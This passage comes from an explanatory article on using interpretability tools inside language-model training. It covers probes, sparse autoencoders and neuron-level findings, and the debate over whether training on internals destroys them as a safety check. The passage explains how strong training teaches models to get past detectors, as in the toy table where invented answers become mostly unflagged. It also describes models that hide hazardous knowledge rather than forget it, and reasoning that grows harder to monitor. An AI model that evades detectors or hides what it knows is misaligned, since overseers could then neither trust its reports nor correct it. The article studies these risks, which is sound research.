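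In a first test, the researchers added mentions of goblins to 5% of the training data, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. All the remedies they tried substantially reduced these mentions. They then turned to a real problem, how models respond to harmful requests, and tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adjusting the reward was the only remedy that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from preference training. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit, so they dropped it from these experiments.

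Steering failed at first, for a reason similar to the one in the pirate example. The researchers added a refusal direction while the model trained on the preferred answers, and the same direction then had less effect on the finished model. They suspect that the model had learned to work around the direction, because it was still being trained on data that encouraged the opposite behaviour. Steering on the rejected answers worked better.

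Traits that occur together were hard to separate. Trying to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced emojis and tables as well. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective than ordinary probes but removed less of the formatting, perhaps because the autoencoder splits "bold" into several narrower features and the correction applied to only some of them.

The remedies were least successful on the narrow behaviours that only the forecasts had revealed. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four of these, including the flattery about physics and the invented links. Even when they reported only the best remedy for each, the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links, and it was partial. For the strange fan fiction, they filtered out the matching examples, but the model still learned some of the behaviour. The data from an earlier stage of training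 contained a much larger group of similar stories. A forecast can therefore identify examples that teach a behaviour without showing that they are its only source.

Goodfire is building these techniques into Silico, a product for companies that train models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci and Olmo, has published an approving account of Goodfire's experiments, but the account doesn't include a replication. Other researchers could check the forecasts because Ai2 has released the data, recipes and checkpoints.

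### Use on frontier models

None of these experiments used a frontier model, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam acknowledged in early 2026 that Goodfire's training techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

The related methods that frontier developers are known to use don't require measuring the model's internals. Shilov and colleagues report that these developers increasingly filter dangerous material out of pre-training data, and Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. Anthropic researchers co-wrote the Wikipedia and switchable-modules studies, but this doesn't show that the company trains Claude that way. Forecasting from preference data may be the easiest of these methods to adopt, since a developer can run it before training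 and then change only the dataset.

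## What stands between a mechanistic finding and a usable training method?

Suppose a language model invents links, and researchers trace this behaviour to one feature in its activations. To use this in training, a developer needs the feature to be real, to matter in answers thousands of tokens long, and to keep its meaning while the weights change. Training on it also has to work better than adding good examples to the data, and somebody has to want to do it. Few findings meet all these conditions, and meeting one can make another harder to meet.

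### Are these the right parts?

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would break models into usable parts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how that hope faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams reported different features in the same model. A feature labelled "God" might also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

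*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several known faults of these tools, including dead features, which never activate, and duplicate features. Another is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a narrower feature covers them instead. If the "insect" feature is inactive whenever the "ant" feature is active, a developer who uses the "insect" feature to exclude insects from training will fail to exclude ants.

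The case for autoencoders rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that when a network has too few neurons, unrelated concepts share them. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including Cammarata himself, had misread the evidence for this. The most famous mixed neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks the neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, including those of flames and foxes. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately.

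His 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable, partly because they come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, using GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, though the tools and the definition of success also changed.

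Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines "a single meaning" too loosely. He also worries that knowing a neuron's main function won't fully explain what it does in combination with other neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says his percentages depend on how one counts weak activations.

Other work supports at least part of his case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems to mix two concepts, because it activates for both the password-cracking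 tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or less.

Neurons would be convenient for training because they are already in the weights. Each one contributes

a(x) · v

to the activations, where a(x) is how active it is on input x and v is a fixed list of weights. A developer can find v without training a second network to translate. The rank-one adapters that produced emergent misalignment have almost the same form. Even so, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, so having readable parts doesn't mean that a developer can change just one.

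### Long attempts

Many mechanistic studies explain the prediction of a single token, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. The circuits for 36 + 59 and for the capital of Texas are examples. Reinforcement learning, however, trains on whole attempts. A model that makes 64 attempts at a problem, each 20,000 tokens long, makes 1.28 million predictions that would need explaining, and it may receive only one score per attempt.

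Sampling is another difficulty, and Goodfire counts it among the main unsolved ones. The model picks its tokens at random, so a small change in the weights either leaves a given token unchanged or replaces it with a different one, which may change the rest of the attempt. The final answer therefore doesn't vary smoothly with an early computation, and can't be traced back to it the way the output of a single prediction can.

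A developer doesn't always need to explain a model's whole attempt. Goodfire's hallucination probes, for example, flagged individual claims in long answers without tracing how the model came to make them. Model size may also matter less than it used to, since Cammarata reports similar findings about neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Developers could also read the model's written reasoning, which is much easier to follow than activations but is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability is therefore most needed for long, partly unwritten reasoning, which is also where current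 methods work worst.

### Labels that go out of date

Cammarata watched a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" come to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A label that was right early in training would have been wrong later. Goodfire suggests this kind of change may be the hardest technical problem, because a model's parts also adapt to one another as they change.

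Training can make a probe outdated by changing the direction along which the model represents a trait. Suppose the probe measures the trait along the original direction, and training rotates the model's direction by an angle φ. The probe then detects only cos φ of the original signal. It loses 13% of the signal at 30°, half at 60° and all of it at 90°, even though the model represents the trait as strongly as before.

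How far directions turn probably depends on the stage of training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals and concluded that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons had after pre-training. Goodfire also expects its methods to help mainly after pre-training, when most of the model's internal structure has formed. Its hallucination probes still worked on the model after reinforcement learning. Drift is likely to be a much larger problem during pre-training, where nobody has shown that a label made at one checkpoint stays accurate over the next trillion tokens of training.

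A developer can avoid drift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, or by measuring before training and changing only the data. Refitting the probe regularly, every hundred steps or so, is a more obvious remedy, but *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes it as one of the more worrying techniques. If training works against each new probe in turn, the model may end up with representations that no such probe can read.

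### When the measurement becomes the target

Training increases whatever behaviour the score rewards. If the score includes a detector's output, it rewards both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the detector misses.

A toy calculation shows how much can depend on the strength of training. Suppose a model either admits that it doesn't know something (score 0.6) or makes up an answer. An invented answer scores 1 because graders like confident answers, or 0 if a detector flags it. As in the discussion of preference data, training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger training. Before training, the detector flags 499 of every 500 invented answers.

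| | Admits not knowing | Invented and flagged | Invented and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Mild training (β = 0.1) | 90.0% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Strong training (β = 0.05) | 14.4% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Strong training, honest answers score 0.9 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Mild training cuts invented answers from 50% to 10%, but strong training raises them to 86%. After strong training the detector no longer flags any answers, so a developer who watched only the detector would think strong training had worked even better than mild training.

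This outcome isn't inevitable. In the last row, the model has a good enough alternative to invention, and even strong training mostly favours the alternative. The Google DeepMind essay similarly argues that an intervention to shape how a model generalises has to be very robust if getting around it is the only way to do well on a task. If there is another way, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than the other way is to learn. Goodfire calls this "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the method that calculates gradients.

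Some designs have held up in tests so far. Goodfire says that rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of the model remained effective over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that it has found other ways to modify gradients that the model did not learn to circumvent. These are the company's own results, and the methods could still fail under stronger training or with a more capable model.

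### Simpler methods

A method can overcome all of these problems and still not be worth using if simpler methods work better. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of steering language models. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often did better in it than the interpretability methods. The Astral Codex Ten post similarly reports that attempts to use autoencoder features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally failed to beat simpler tools.

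Later results are a little better. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, based on what activates them and what they add to the output. Adding those neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their main advantage is therefore that they need no extra training, which is useful when nobody has collected examples of a behaviour.

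AxBench is only indirect evidence about training, because it tests steering and a developer may have different options when changing the weights. There are few direct comparisons, with mixed results, and none yet for layer-wise self-distillation. Preventative steering clearly beat inoculation prompts only where a prompt couldn't bring out the trait, but Goodfire's probes beat the model's own written grades. Internal methods seem most promising where the model has information it can't put into words, or where the developer can't describe the problem in a prompt.

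Adding methods that use a model's internals to training software also takes engineering work. The Google DeepMind essay calls doing this in a frontier company's highly optimised software a "massive pain". When a commenter questioned this, the author conceded that scoring finished attempts with a probe would be only fairly annoying, but still expected companies to do it only for a significant gain, because a broken training run is expensive. A reply estimated that the work would take a few days at most.

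At least one mechanistic finding has led to a better design. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, condense what they have read into a summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. Older state-space models had no counterpart to induction heads. According to Orgad and colleagues, this finding directly influenced Mamba, a state-space model in which the input affects how the summary changes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the same discovery with two other improved designs, H3 and BASED. None of these designs requires developers to measure activations during training. Designers learned from the finding what was missing, and could then test their changes in the ordinary way.

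### What researchers are rewarded for

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability research has plenty of methods but lacks incentives to make them useful. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside the field that they wouldn't have made otherwise. Reviewers accept papers for a new method alone and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve a score on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent.

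Their evidence includes a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The figure is hard to interpret. It may look high because one critical reviewer was enough to count a paper, but people who submit to a workshop on this topic have presumably tried to be actionable, so the share elsewhere could well be higher. The evidence also includes an earlier citation study, which found that most papers citing interpretability work don't credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

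The largest interpretability teams have already shifted towards more practical work. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind called for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers work on specific problems rather than only trying to reverse-engineer models. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does some basic research on how models generalise.

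*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it is unfair to require interpretability findings to beat ordinary methods. Researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside a model and then compete with methods that skip that work, so the requirement selects for findings that pass the test rather than findings that produce understanding. Induction heads support this objection, since the people who first described them had no new architecture to offer and would have failed a demand for immediate results. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to say what a finding could be used for and, where possible, to test it against ordinary methods, but they don't demand immediate results.

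Goodfire argues that training could supply the missing benchmark, because researchers can measure whether a tool makes training produce the desired result. But this would mean optimising models with the tools that many people want to reserve for checking them.

### Does training on interpretability spoil it as a check?

Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's output and reserve their tools for inspecting how it produced that output for detecting misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

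Shone and Dunlap's work shows how useful an independent check can be. They examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and inspecting neurons helped show how it was hidden. If the training had also rewarded harmless-looking neurons, the same inspection might have revealed nothing.

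Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the critics' argument about language models as people now build them. He defends the method only for a different kind of system, based on the brain. People feel bad when they believe that a friend they can't see is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system uses some of the contents of our beliefs. But we don't generally learn to feel better by believing something false. He explains this by proposing that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change to predict events, while rewards change desires, so a reward based on a belief doesn't directly make that belief harder to detect.

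Byrnes later corrected this, adding that the system could still learn to evade the detector. Rewards won't directly create a plan that deceives without triggering the alarm, but if the system happens to have one and tries it, they will make it more common, just as the 0.1% of missed inventions grew in the toy calculation. He still considers the approach worth studying, though it may fail for other reasons. Language models have no such separation. One reader proposed using gradient routing to confine updates from interpretability to "desire" weights, but admitted that no such weights may exist.

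The Google DeepMind essay argues that training on a model's internals is not fundamentally different from training on its outputs, which developers already do, because all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. It adds that whether interpretability works as a final check is not settled, so critics may be protecting a check that doesn't exist yet. A commenter added that reward models, which developers have long used to score answers, are basically probes on a network's last layer.

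The strongest reply in that discussion is that developers who train on behaviour can still inspect the model's written reasoning and then its activations, whereas those who train on the activations have nothing further to inspect. If the bad behaviour disappears after they train on the activations, it may have become undetectable. The essay's author answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may still work when another fails.

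Goodfire's proposal depends on this being true. Goodfire would train with one set of tools and test with another. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, so they might be sparse autoencoders. The tests run only once, before release, so they can be slow and thorough, using activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire admits that the tools may not be independent enough, because the most successful ones rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things. Activation oracles rely on fewer such assumptions, but so far they are much less reliable than they need to be, as the tests on planted quirks showed.

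### An experiment that could decide it

Much of this is an empirical question that researchers could test. They could start with a habit that someone can verify without looking inside the model, such as making up facts. The model should have picked it up in ordinary training, because planted habits can be unusually easy to find. They would then train copies of the model to drop the habit in five ways:

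- with a penalty based on looking up the claims, which uses no internals
- with a reward from a probe on a frozen copy
- with a reward from a probe on the model being trained
- with the same reward, but refitting the probe regularly
- with gradients passing through the probe itself

Training would stop when the copies made up facts equally often on new questions. A second team, who didn't know which copy was which, would then try to spot the remaining inventions using tools that had played no part in the training, including new probes, an oracle and single neurons. The result to compare is

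catch rate = invented facts flagged / all invented facts

with every tool set to raise false alarms equally often. Matching the copies matters, because otherwise a copy might have fewer flags simply because it invented less. With 300 inventions from each copy, a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70% would be nearly three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be chance.

The critics would be wrong about the frozen-probe design, at least at that scale, if the catch rate were as high for the frozen-probe copy as for the one trained without internals. If it were lower, they would be right even though the model had become more truthful. If the oracle and the new probes failed together, splitting the tools between training and testing wouldn't help much. The comparison should be repeated with much longer training, since the toy calculation gives opposite answers for mild and strong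 optimisation.

Goodfire has done a small part of this by showing that its reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. But it had used those same probes in training, so the result is little evidence about whether other tools would still work. Made-up facts are also an easy case, because anyone can check them. The critics worry most about deception, which is much harder to verify, and according to the Google DeepMind essay, no lie detector for language models can be trusted yet.
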